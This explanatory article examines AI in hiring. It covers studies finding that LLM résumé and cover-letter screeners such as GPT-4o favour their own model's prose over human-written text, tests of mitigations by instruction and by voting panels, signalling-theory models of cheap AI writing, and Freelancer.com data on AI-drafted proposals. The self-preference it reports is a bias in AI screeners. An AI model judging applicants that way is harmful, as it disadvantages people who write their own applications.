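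The researchers report that applicants who used the screener's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries. The gap was largest in sales and accounting, and smallest in car-related jobs and agriculture. The paper gives no formula for these percentages. In the chart behind them, the figures appear to be an AI percentage minus a human percentage, and the researchers also used "more likely" for simple differences in their earlier results. The table shows how many of the four shortlist places each kind of summary would win under three possible readings of the percentages.

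| How the percentage might work | At 23% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in share of the four places | 2.5 AI, 1.5 human | 3.2 AI, 0.8 human |
| Difference in each summary's chance of selection | 2.6 AI, 1.4 human | 3.5 AI, 0.5 human |
| AI summaries' chance relative to human ones (the literal meaning) | 2.2 AI, 1.8 human | 2.5 AI, 1.5 human |

In sales, model-written summaries were four times as likely as human-written ones to be shortlisted under the first reading, seven times as likely under the second, and 1.6 times as likely under the literal reading. If the chart shows differences, as seems likely, the published phrase considerably understates the simulated advantage.

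Even so, the simulation is a poor guide to a real vacancy. No employer receives two applications from each person that differ only in the summary. The printed prompt is a request for the best candidates "for the role" but includes no description of the role. The pool also contains no summaries by a different model, so the simulation can't show that using the employer's model is better than using another. It shows an advantage over people who used no model, and surveys suggest they are now a minority of applicants.

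The simulated advantage is also smaller than the one in the paired tests. If the screeners had chosen four different people and then applied their preferences from those tests, almost every place would have gone to a model-written summary. In a larger pool, a strong applicant's own summary could evidently beat a model-written summary of a weaker applicant.

### An instruction and a vote

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the bias. In the first, they instructed the screener to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the second, they combined the original screener's vote with those of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which they chose because they showed little self-preference.

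The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows the bias that would remain if coin flips replaced the two small models.

| Screener | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote | With two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% | 36% |

The instruction worked well for Llama-3.3-70B, but GPT-4o still chose its own text about 80% of the time. The Robert H. Smith School of Business says that the two strategies cut the bias by more than half, but the instruction alone did so for only one of the three models. Its partial success also does not prove that self-recognition caused the bias. The instruction mentions AI writing in general, so it could equally have weakened a preference for any model's prose. Karvonen and Marks's instructions against bias failed under realistic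 prompts, and Xu and colleagues did not test theirs under such prompts.

The vote looks more effective, but random votes alone would produce much of the improvement. Take a screener that chooses its own text 91 times in 100, and add two voters that toss coins. If the screener votes for its own text, that text wins unless both coins go against it, which gives it a 75% chance. If the screener votes for the human text, its own text can win only if both coins favour it, a 25% chance. The overall probability that its own text wins is:

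0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.705

The bias is then 2 × 0.705 − 1 = 0.41, or 41%, so adding two voters that choose at random would halve the original bias of 82%.

The reported 30% is lower still, but it need not reflect better judgement either. When the two small models agree, they outvote the screener, and when they disagree, the screener decides. If the small models have no overall preference, the remaining bias is the original bias multiplied by how often they disagree. Two coins disagree half the time. Two models that disagreed 37% of the time would bring the bias down to 30%, and they might agree that often simply because both tend to answer "A". Another possibility is that the small models slightly favoured human text. (The reported figures include the regression adjustment, so the comparison with coins is approximate.)

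Random votes also make the screener less accurate. If it could pick the better of two applicants 90 times in 100, a majority vote with two coin flips would reduce that to 70. The small models may do better than coin flips, but Xu and colleagues report only the fall in bias, not whether the panel still chose the stronger summaries. Employers should measure both bias and accuracy before adopting a vote, and should probably use voters that can judge an application competently on their own.

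### Newer models with a job post and a full résumé

A larger experiment from November 2026 fills several of these gaps. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, used the same public collection of résumés but had models write cover letters for ten real job posts. For each post they chose 50 candidates, 25 who fitted the job well and 25 who fitted it moderately. Eleven models each wrote a letter for every candidate, which produced 5,500 letters. Nine of the eleven also acted as screeners and scored each candidate from 1 to 10 on the résumé alone, the letter alone, and both together. They did each scoring four times, for a total of 414,000 scores.

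The researchers compared writers by how far each letter's score was above or below the average that the same screener gave all eleven letters for that candidate. When screeners saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and those by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 below. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, came second at +0.44, well ahead of the newer GPT-5-mini at −0.12. The screeners largely agreed on which writers were best.

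Once the screeners could also read the résumé, these differences shrank. The largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points, and GPT-4o-mini dropped slightly below average. By comparison, strong candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderate ones on their résumés alone. This suggests that the writer matters far less in a complete application than in Xu and colleagues' test, which showed only the summaries.

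Some self-preference remained, although Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none when it had both documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above average, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. But other screeners also scored these three models' letters above average. Subtracting how far above average the other eight screeners scored each model's letters, on average, leaves a self-preference of about 0.13 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.08 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

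Small differences in scores can still change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked candidates by résumé alone, then added cover letters to see who stayed in the top 25. When one model wrote all the letters, about two of the 25 were displaced. They also tested letters by one model for the top 25 and by another for the bottom 25. Displacement was greatest when the stronger candidates had letters by Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones had letters by DeepSeek V3.2. On average, 1.8 more strong candidates fell out of the top 25 than if everyone had used Llama-3.1-8B. This is a worst case, since in practice strong applicants do not all use the weakest tool.

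The researchers also found that the strongest factor in the screeners' scores was by far tailoring, measured as the similarity between the letter and the job post, followed by readability. Nineteen or twenty such features, depending on whether the screener saw the résumé, predicted the scores almost as well as the writer's identity did, which leaves little for self-recognition to explain. It is also debatable whether the preference is a bias, because employers have always wanted letters that answer the job post, though the preference is harder to defend when the tailoring comes from the applicant's choice of chatbot.

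The choice of screener matters too, but no model was the most neutral in every setting. Pagan and colleagues scored each screener's bias by adding up how far its average rank for each writer was from the middle rank. A score of 0 means no preference among writers, and 30 means the screener ranked them in the same strict order for every candidate. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased screener when given only letters, at 11.2, and the least biased when also given résumés, at 6.3. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 10.7 to 14.9 when résumés were added. An employer therefore has to test a screener with the documents it will read.

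Pagan and colleagues argue that the pattern harms poorer applicants, because the two lowest-ranked writers were small models that people can run free on a laptop. But both models have about 8 billion parameters, so their low scores may be due to their size. Applicants who can't pay for a model are also more likely to use a free chatbot in a browser than to install a model themselves.

Models wrote all the letters in this experiment, so it cannot show whether newer screeners still prefer a chatbot's letter to one an applicant wrote unaided. That preference was by far the largest effect Xu and colleagues found.

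## What signalling theory predicts when writing is cheap

Pagan and colleagues found that AI screeners prefer tailored letters. This preference would do little harm if tailored letters still came mainly from strong applicants, as they may have done when tailoring one took an evening. Economists use signalling theory to explain when such work reveals ability, and several have recently extended it to AI.

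### Spence's argument, with a cover letter

Michael Spence set out signalling theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the main example. In Qian and Yu's summary (*Screening AI-equipped applicants*, 2026), how much an action reveals about a worker depends on how much its cost differs between types of worker. A diploma or a letter can therefore be a useful signal even if it does nothing to improve the person's work.

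In an invented example, an applicant gains 10 points if the employer believes they are strong. Writing a tailored letter takes 4 points' worth of time and effort for a strong applicant but 12 for a weak one, perhaps because the weak applicant has to hunt for relevant experience to mention.

| Illustration | Strong applicant | Weak applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from writing when the letter costs 4 or 12 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
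| Gain from writing when the letter costs 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

When a letter takes as much effort to write as it used to, only strong applicants write one. An employer who takes a letter as proof of strength is always right, so neither side has a reason to behave differently. This is a separating outcome, in which strong and weak applicants send different signals.

If AI cuts both costs to 1, everyone writes. This is a pooling outcome, in which both kinds of applicant send the same signal, so it reveals nothing about which kind they are. If 30% of applicants are strong, a letter now implies only a 30% chance that its writer is strong, so it is worth 3 to the applicant instead of 10. Applicants keep writing as long as employers treat a missing letter as a sign of weakness, because 3 − 1 is still better than nothing. The gain for strong applicants falls from 6 to 2, and for weak ones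 it rises from 0 to 2. All of them would save 1 if employers stopped asking for letters.

Information theory can measure what the employer has lost. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Before reading anything, an employer who knows that 30% of applicants are strong has this much uncertainty about each one:

−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits

In the separating outcome, the letter removes all uncertainty about whether an applicant is strong, so it carries 0.88 bits, compared with zero in the pooling outcome. The information falls quickly as weak applicants start to write. If all 30 strong applicants in a hundred write and only 14 of the 70 weak ones do too, the letter carries 0.48 bits, little more than half as much as in the separating outcome. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulates the zero-information extreme for a real online labour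 market.

### Cheap letters and equal letters

The letter in the example became useless because its cost became the same for everyone. Suppose AI had instead cut both costs to a tenth, 0.4 for strong applicants and 1.2 for weak ones. One letter would no longer separate them, but an employer could ask for nine pieces of tailored writing. These would cost a strong applicant 3.6 and a weak one 10.8, so only strong applicants would apply, at a slightly lower cost than the original 4.

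If the cost per piece fell to 0.8 for strong applicants and 1.2 for weak ones, writing nine pieces would still distinguish the two groups, but it would cost each strong applicant 7.2. If the cost were the same for both groups, no amount of writing would distinguish them.

*Performance Manipulation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. AI produces complete pooling only if employers keep evaluating people the same way. A test of routine work ends in pooling once AI is good enough at it, so the paper proposes rewarding the creative part of a task, where ability still makes a difference. Employers would have to keep revising such tests as models improve. The paper also notes that AI can help people learn faster, so pooling would be permanent only if AI's capability grew faster than its effect on human skill.

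This kind of repair is unlikely to work well for cover letters. Once a letter is fluent, accurate and closely matched to the post, an employer can't ask much more of it, and no employer wants to read several letters from each applicant.

### When AI makes applicants easier to tell apart

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, drop the assumption that AI makes everyone's letter the same. In their model, the quality of an applicant's letter is a sum:

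*s* = *a* + *e* + *g* + *ε*

Here *a* is effort, *e* is expertise, *g* is the boost the applicant gets from AI, and *ε* is noise. The employer sees only *s* and wants to know *e*. Everyone has the same incentive to make an effort, so the employer can allow for effort. The employer can also allow for the average boost, but can't see how much AI helped each applicant.

The employer's average squared error in judging expertise is (1 − *ρ*²)*σ*², where *σ*² is the variance of expertise among applicants and *ρ* is the correlation between expertise and letter quality. Whether AI raises or lowers *ρ* depends mainly on the covariance between an applicant's expertise (*e*) and how much AI improves their letter (*g*). This covariance is positive if AI helps experts more and negative if it helps non-experts more.

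For one of their charts, Cowgill and colleagues set the variance of expertise and of noise to 1, and the variance of the AI boost to 2. Those values produce the errors below. An error of 1 would mean the employer learned nothing from the letter.

| Who gains from AI | Covariance | Employer's error | Variance of letter quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | – | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Non-experts gain much more | −1.2 | 0.98 | 1.6 |
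| Gains unrelated to expertise | 0 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| Experts gain somewhat more | 0.5 | 0.55 | 5.0 |
| Experts gain much more | 1.0 | 0.33 | 6.0 |

The second row matches recruiters' complaint that applicants now look alike. But letters can also become less informative while growing more varied. When the boost from AI is unrelated to expertise, the variance of letter quality doubles and the employer's error rises by half, because some people are better with chatbots than others. If AI gave everybody the same boost, the error would stay at 0.50.

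In the last row, AI makes screening more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues illustrate how this might happen with an informal test by the science communicator Cleo Abram, who has no art training. Abram and a professional artist each made pictures with and without an image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results. The generator improved both people's pictures, but the artist, who could ask for specific techniques, gained more. An expert applicant might know what to ask a chatbot for and which of its sentences are wrong. In their hiring and investment experiments, Cowgill and colleagues found that accuracy fell on average but rose for people from non-English-speaking countries.

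In the model, accuracy can also improve if AI helps non-experts so much more than experts that the worst letters come from experts. This requires the boost from AI to vary more than twice as widely as expertise, which Cowgill and colleagues doubt is common.

### Standing out at a higher price

Even if employers can still recognise strong applicants, those applicants may have to do more to prove themselves. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies this using two kinds of evidence about applicants. One is written work, which AI can help produce. The other, such as a supervised work trial, is harder to fake, but employers can offer only a limited amount of it.

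Strong applicants have their greatest advantage in the trial, so the easiest way for them to stand out is to rely on it as much as the employer allows. If that isn't enough to deter weak applicants from imitating them, they add written work until weak applicants have nothing to gain overall from copying them. AI makes copying easier, so the written work has to meet a higher standard.

In one of Vaccari's numerical examples, an AI company improves its tool for both groups. The employer can identify every strong applicant before and after the change. But the quality of written work they need rises by 17%, and the total cost of producing all the evidence rises by about 3%, without counting what the company spent on the improvement. (Even so, applicants and AI companies together spend less than strong applicants would have spent without AI.)

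Pooling can also occur in this model because of how companies charge for AI. Suppose a single company sells subscriptions at a flat fee. Once a weak applicant has paid, each further improvement to the letter takes only a little editing, which is less effort than a strong applicant needs to make the same improvement unaided. A slightly better letter is then no evidence that the applicant is strong. To stand out, the strong applicant has to write a much better one, and may decide that it isn't worth it. In another of Vaccari's examples, doing so would lower the strong applicant's payoff by 0.33, while the recognition would raise it by only 0.20, so everyone submits the same evidence.

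In the intermediate case, partial pooling, some weak applicants imitate the strong and the rest submit only the basic letter. An employer can eliminate full pooling by lengthening the work trial and still have partial pooling.

If two or more companies sell the same tool, competition drives the subscription fee to zero and the price per use down to the cost of computing, and strong applicants stand out again. This is mildly encouraging because several companies sell capable chatbots, but the result requires identical tools and theirs differ. A more serious limitation is that Vaccari assumes strong applicants always need less effort than weak ones to edit what the AI produces. If a chatbot's first draft needs no editing, strong applicants lose that advantage, and employers can't tell them from weak applicants without a work trial.

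### Skill at manipulation

Qian and Yu consider a different inequality, in how easily applicants can make themselves look better on paper. They call this manipulation ability, and assume employers can't see it and it is no use in the job. For example, how well a surgeon can polish a résumé with AI is little indication of how well they operate.

The employer sees qualifications and work history, but must infer everything else from a "report", such as a cover letter or a take-home task. An applicant with hidden quality *x* can submit a report of *x* or lower at no cost. A higher report, *r*, costs *c*((*r* − *x*)/*θ*), where *θ* is the applicant's ability to manipulate the report and *c* is a function that rises at an increasing rate. The job is worth 1 to the applicant.

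Suppose the cost is the square of (*r* − *x*)/*θ* and the employer hires anyone whose report reaches *r*. An applicant will make the effort if it costs no more than the job is worth, which works out as:

*x* + *θ* ≥ *r*

The employer wants people with a high *x* but selects on the sum. Consider a hypothetical group with identical visible qualifications. Their hidden quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5, and the employer sets *r* so that half of them pass.

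| Manipulation ability (illustration) | Requirement *r* | Average hidden quality of those who pass | Average cost to those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 to 11 | 6.5 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 101 to 102 | 102 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

When some people become far better at manipulation than others, as in the second row, the report is almost worthless, because the half who pass are barely better than average. In the third row, everyone becomes far better at manipulation by the same amount. The employer raises the requirement and learns as much as in the first row, but successful applicants spend nearly the full value of the job on getting it.

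A cleverer rule than a simple pass mark doesn't solve the problem. Take a strong applicant with quality *x*₁ and ability *θ*₁, and a weaker one with quality *x*₂ but greater manipulation ability *θ*₂. Whatever report wins the job for the first, the second can consider copying it. Qian and Yu prove that under any rule, including one that hires partly at random, the strong applicant's extra chance of getting the job is at most:

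*c*((*x*₁ − *x*₂)/(*θ*₂ − *θ*₁))

With squared costs, a quality gap of 0.5 and an ability gap of 5, the limit is 0.1², or one percentage point. As the gaps in manipulation ability grow, every rule has to treat the two almost alike, and the employer's best option is to hire on visible qualifications. The paper calls this "strategic feature collapse".

The theorem describes a limit, and the approach to it can be extremely slow, so employers can't use it to decide whether to ignore letters today. It also relies on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that AI widens differences in manipulation ability. AI might narrow them if most people paste the same job post into similar free chatbots, and Qian and Yu acknowledge studies in which AI helped weaker writers and applicants most, which their assumption rules out. The second is that manipulation ability is unrelated to hidden quality among people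 with similar records. For a job that involves working with AI all day, a well-made application might be good evidence of hidden quality.

### A second route to the job

For employers who still want to learn something from reports, Qian and Yu propose what they call a dual-track rule.

1. The employer admits everyone whose visible qualifications are above a cutoff, without asking for a report.
2. Some applicants below the cutoff may submit a report. The employer sets the requirement so high that even the best manipulators with the same qualifications can't reach it unless their hidden quality is also high.
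3. The employer raises the cutoff in the first step slightly, so that the total number of hires stays the same.

The second track works because manipulation ability has an upper limit in each group. Even an applicant near that limit falls short if their hidden quality is low, so the few who pass are good. The track doesn't help good applicants who are only average at manipulation, because they fall short too.

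When manipulation ability varies widely, no other rule does noticeably better after subtracting applicants' costs, but the gain is tiny. In one of the paper's examples, hiring on qualifications alone produces a value of 1.375, and the second track adds about 0.0098/*s*, where *s* measures how widely manipulation ability varies. At *s* = 10, it adds about 0.001. An employer who could see hidden quality directly would reach about 1.76, so the rule closes roughly a quarter of 1% of that gap. The rule looks more useful when manipulation ability varies only by a factor of two, where a version of it selects much the same people as a far more complicated rule optimised by computer.

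The rule also requires the employer to know the upper limit on manipulation, which presumably changes whenever a better model comes out. Its first step is more practical. An employer who will interview someone on their record alone has no reason to demand a letter as well. Employers may demand one anyway, because the burden falls on the applicant. Qian and Yu construct a case in which the requirement doesn't change who gets hired, but the burden of meeting it cancels out almost everything successful applicants gain from the job.

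### Applicants without a record

Hiring on qualifications and experience is hardest on people who have little of either. Qian and Yu discuss a model of this by Ashlagi and colleagues (2026), in which the employer judges applicants on their experience and on imperfect application materials. As AI makes the materials less informative, the employer gives more weight to experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have done the job well.

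An invented example shows how. An employer interviews anyone who seems at least 50% likely to be strong. Among applicants with no experience, 20% are strong. Before AI, 90% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones write a good letter, so an inexperienced applicant with a good letter has this chance of being strong:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

That is enough for an interview. If AI enables 70% of weak applicants to write a good letter, the figure drops to 24%, and the same person is rejected with the same letter. An experienced applicant from a group in which 60% are strong still gets an interview, because their figure is 66%.

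The remedy in Ashlagi and colleagues' model is to add a fairly cheap assessment between the application and the expensive final evaluation. In the example, passing a short test that 90% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones pass would raise the probability that the inexperienced applicant is strong from 24% to 74%. This only works if applicants can't have AI take the test for them. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports that employers on a freelance platform shifted towards work histories after an AI letter-writing tool arrived.

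### More applications for the same jobs

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of applicants, but AI also makes it easier to apply for more jobs. Bagga and Mann (2026), in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring*, model the last time this happened, when job search moved online. Each worker in the model is permanently either a stronger or a weaker type. Employers can't see which, but they can pay for an imperfect signal. Bagga and Mann set the cost of applying so that the model reproduces the rise in applications between the late 1990s and the late 2010s, then examine what else changes.

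| In the model | 1998–2000 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly applications, stronger workers | 9.2 | 19.3 |
| Monthly applications, weaker workers | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| Chance of a job per application, stronger workers | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| Chance of a job per application, weaker workers | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Months unemployed, stronger workers | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Months unemployed, weaker workers | 5.0 | 8.0 |

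(The chances per application come from dividing the model's job-finding rates by its application rates.)

Stronger and weaker workers both send twice as many applications. Stronger workers find work no faster, while weaker workers take three months longer because employers with more applicants become choosier and reject more people about whom they have no good signal. Weaker workers keep applying during those extra months, so their share of applicants rises from 32% to 40%. Employers spend 28% more on screening for each hire.

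The model fits some of the historical data well. It produces a 73% rise in the average length of unemployment, compared with 71% in the United States, though other things also changed over those twenty years. For AI, Bagga and Mann add a second effect: employers get worse signals. They estimate that this offsets about half of the fall in application costs, and that on balance AI speeds up the changes that online job search began.

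### A screener that rewards model prose

In all these models, the employer knows that applicants can use AI and so gives less weight to their letters. A screener that favours model-written text instead scores those letters higher. The effect on the shortlist depends on which applicants use AI.

Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants are strong, and that half of the strong applicants and 80% of the weak ones use a chatbot. These figures are invented, but such a difference is plausible, and in Vaccari's model weak applicants are the first to find AI assistance worth buying. The tool users are then 15 strong applicants and 56 weak ones. If the screener shortlists only tool users and otherwise chooses at random, the strong share of the shortlist is:

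15 / (15 + 56) ≈ 21%

Choosing applicants at random would give a shortlist that is 30% strong. The 29 applicants who wrote their own letters include the other 15 strong ones, so a shortlist of non-users would be 52% strong. In this example, knowing whether an applicant used the tool gives a little information about whether they are strong, about 0.06 bits, but the screener favours users, who are less likely to be strong.

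A weaker preference does less damage, but most of the harm arrives early.

| Screener's preference (illustration) | Strong share of shortlist |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Tool users twice as likely to be chosen | 26% |
| Tool users ten times as likely to be chosen | 22% |
| Only tool users chosen | 21% |

Xu and colleagues measured a preference of about ten to one in GPT-4o when it judged summaries alone. The preference would probably be weaker in a screener that also read the résumé.

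The effect would reverse if strong applicants used the tool more than weak ones. If 80% of the strong and half of the weak used it, a shortlist of users would be 41% strong. And if applicants learn that screeners reward model prose, those who write their own letters have a reason to start using the tool. Once everyone uses it, the screeners' preference no longer works against strong applicants, and the shortlist is 30% strong, the same as a random draw.

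## Evidence from an online labour market

In theory, AI can make a cover letter worthless, leave its value intact or raise it, depending on which applicants it helps most. Two teams of economists have examined what happened in practice, using internal records from Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs, such as building a web page, and freelancers around the world compete for them. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Cui and colleagues studied about 114,000 web-programming and internet-marketing jobs from January to September 2023.

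Each application consists of a price, called a bid, and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. The platform ranks applications mainly by the worker's reputation, a score based on past jobs and reviews, and ignores the bid and the proposal. The employer reads some of the applications, may message a few applicants, and hires one applicant or nobody.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In April 2023 Freelancer.com added its own tool, the AI Bid Writer, which drafts a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile with one click. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it. The researchers could see which proposals were written with the tool, but employers couldn't. Neither research team could tell when a worker had pasted in text from ChatGPT.

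### Two ways to measure tailoring

Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, compare each proposal with its job post and answer nine questions with 0, 1 or 2. Five questions are about tailoring. They ask whether the worker has read the details, avoided stock phrases, understood the goal, understood how hard the job is, and offered a plan or a specific question. The other four are about relevant skills, experience, clear English and professional tone. The tailoring questions count double:

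*s* = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points)

The score runs from 0 to 18. If a proposal differs by less than 4% from another one by the same worker, its tailoring points drop to zero, because the worker must have copied it.

To measure effort, the researchers timed how long each worker took between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half, and half took 42 seconds or less. Even so, the time spent made a difference. For a job on an online blanket shop, one worker spent 33 seconds on a list of general skills and scored 6. Another spent just over two minutes, named the features the employer wanted, and scored 14.79. After the AI Bid Writer was introduced, a worker used it to apply for a job on a car-finance website and scored the same 14.79 in 31 seconds.

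Since many models prefer model-written text, a model may be a poor judge of whether AI improved tailoring. Galdin and Silbert compared some of their model's scores with those of human readers and found that the model disagreed with a reader no more than two readers disagreed with each other. They also found similar patterns with simpler measures of similarity.

Cui and colleagues used one of those simpler measures. It counts the words that a proposal shares with the job post and gives more weight to unusual ones:

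weight of a word = its frequency in the text × log(*N* / (1 + *n*))

Here *N* is the number of texts in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. The weights turn each text into a vector, and the tailoring score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, from 0 to 1. This measure can't favour a model's style, but it is crude. For a job that involved horizontal scrolling, a proposal that offered "Vertical Scrolling" and ended "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.339, while a more polished but generic proposal scored 0.001.

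### What tailoring was worth before ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert estimated how tailoring, bid price, reputation, speed of applying and country affected an applicant's chance of being hired. They included only applications that the employer had probably seen, judging by clicks and the order of the list, which came to about 12 per job. An increase of one standard deviation in tailoring improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149.

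Employers also paid for general qualities such as good English and relevant skills, though only about a quarter as much as for tailoring. The paper says that employers' valuation of the four general questions was not significantly different from zero, but its own estimates put the value of a one-standard-deviation increase at $6.58, with a coefficient about seven times its standard error.

Employers had good reason to value tailoring. When the same worker spent twice as long on a proposal, its tailoring score was about 0.4 points higher, so the score partly reflected effort. Among workers who got the job, those whose proposals were one standard deviation more tailored were about 4.7 percentage points more likely to finish it with a five-star rating, after adjusting for reputation, bid and country. Also adjusting for time spent on the proposal reduced this difference by 41%.

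This fits Spence's account of a costly signal, but the signal may have reflected how much a worker wanted the job as well as their skill. Either is useful to an employer choosing among strangers.

### What changed afterwards

The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the last four months of Galdin and Silbert's data, which start in late March 2024. The completion figures are their estimates multiplied by the standard deviation of the tailoring score.

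| Measure | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Extra chance of a five-star job per standard deviation of tailoring | 4.7 points | 1.2 points, not significant |

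Proposals written with the platform's tool had an average score of 11.88, more than twice the old average. Scores across all proposals also varied more than before, which can happen in Cowgill and colleagues' model when AI helps some people much more than others. Employers could still see differences in tailoring but gave them less weight.

Spending more time on a proposal also stopped being a reliable way to get a high score. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower, even among proposals by the same worker.

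The decline began soon after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, a proposal that scored three points higher had a 30% to 40% better chance of success. After the platform launched its own tool, that advantage fell to about 10%.

Tailoring kept nearly 60% of its dollar value, so Galdin and Silbert overstate the change in employers' behaviour when they say the signal collapsed. The estimated link between tailoring and completed jobs fell further. That link almost certainly weakened, but the data can't show that it disappeared, because the later estimate rests on only 1,659 hired workers, compared with 8,185 before ChatGPT, and its margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 3.5 points.

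### A simulated market without signals

A comparison over time can't isolate the effect of easier writing, because AI changed other things too. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* mentions that employers may already have been giving some of these jobs to AI. Galdin and Silbert therefore modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the signal from the model.

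1. Each applicant has an ability and a cost, which is the lowest payment they would accept for the job. The employer sees neither.
2. The applicant chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. Effort costs abler applicants less.
3. Effort raises the tailoring score, but luck also affects it.
4. The employer uses the score and the applicant's visible characteristics to estimate ability, then weighs that estimate against the bid.

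An applicant with cost *c* and ability *a* chooses the bid *b* and effort *e* that maximise:

*P*(*b*, *e*) × (*b* − *c*) − *e*² / (2 exp(*a*))

*P* is the chance of getting the job, so the first part is the expected profit and the second is the cost of writing. The researchers can estimate *P* from past hiring. They then work backwards to find the cost and ability that would make each applicant's actual choices the best ones.

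Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worker bids $140 and has a 2% chance of getting the job, and that each extra dollar on the bid would lower that chance by 0.02 points. Asking for one more dollar brings an expected gain of 2 cents. If $140 is the best bid, the expected loss from the lower chance must also be 2 cents, so the worker's profit on the job would be $100 and their cost $40. Ability can be inferred in a similar way, since someone who puts in a lot of effort for a small improvement in their chances presumably finds the effort easy.

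"Ability" in this model is therefore not a measure of programming skill, but it does predict good work. By the paper's estimates, workers with one standard deviation more ability were about 6.6 percentage points more likely to get five stars for a job. Other results are less believable. For example, more than a quarter of the workers have negative costs, meaning that they would pay to do the job. Galdin and Silbert say this is because the model leaves out the future value of a good review.

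Two estimates largely determine what happens without signals. Visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability, so employers have little else to judge it by. More able workers also tend to have higher costs (the correlation is 0.19), which makes it harder for them to compete on price.

In the simulation, employers learn nothing from proposals. Workers compete only on price, employers judge them by the average ability of people with similar visible characteristics, and everything else stays as it was before ChatGPT.

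| Simulated outcome | Change without signals |
|---|---|
| Hiring rate of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring rate of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5%, from $108.02 to $102.68 |
| Share of job posts that lead to a hire | −1.5%, from 40.86% to 40.23% |
| Workers' surplus (pay minus the costs of working and writing) | −4% |
| Employers' surplus (value of the work minus pay) | Up by less than 1% |
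| Total surplus | −1% |

Able workers with high costs lose the most. Hiring falls by 24% for workers in the top fifth for ability and the most expensive fifth, and by 15% for those in the top fifth for ability and the cheapest fifth. Employers lose almost nothing, because lower pay makes up for hiring less able workers.

Tuck School of Business calls this an "alarmingly dystopian race-to-the-bottom". In this simulation, though, losing the signal mostly changes who gets the work. The loss is serious for the most able workers, but total surplus falls by only 1%.

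These outcomes are simulated, using a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT. The simulation assumes that proposals lose all their information, whereas employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight. Employers in the model also can't respond by interviewing or testing more people. Actual winning bids fell by about 5% after ChatGPT, from $113 to $108, but this is weak support for the simulation because the average of all bids fell by nearly as much and the average number of applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63.

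### Workers with and without the tool

Cui and colleagues used the launch of the AI Bid Writer to estimate its effect on the people who could use it. They compared 3,853 workers whose plans included the tool with 14,395 whose plans did not:

effect = (change for workers with access) − (change for workers without access)

The workers with access were far more active, sending about 19 applications in an active week, compared with 2 for those without access. This difference alone doesn't invalidate the comparison, which uses changes over time rather than levels, but the comparison does assume that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tool. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out five weeks before the tool's launch and may have affected the two groups differently, so Cui and colleagues also have to assume that its effect had settled within a month.

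Access to the tool raised the average tailoring score by 0.021, or 19%. Workers with access didn't use the tool for most of their applications, so the effect of using it was much larger, an increase of 161%. Workers who had previously written generic proposals improved most. The tool therefore narrowed the gap between good and poor writers, which is the pattern that most reduces what employers can learn from tailoring.

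The evidence that access also helped workers get callbacks is weaker. A callback here means the employer started a private chat. Access raised the callback rate by an estimated 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.37%, a relative increase of about 5%. The estimate is significant at the 5% level, but not when the two groups' trends are allowed to differ slightly. Cui and colleagues now call it only suggestive. In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, they estimated a gain of 0.43 points that was significant only at the 10% level.

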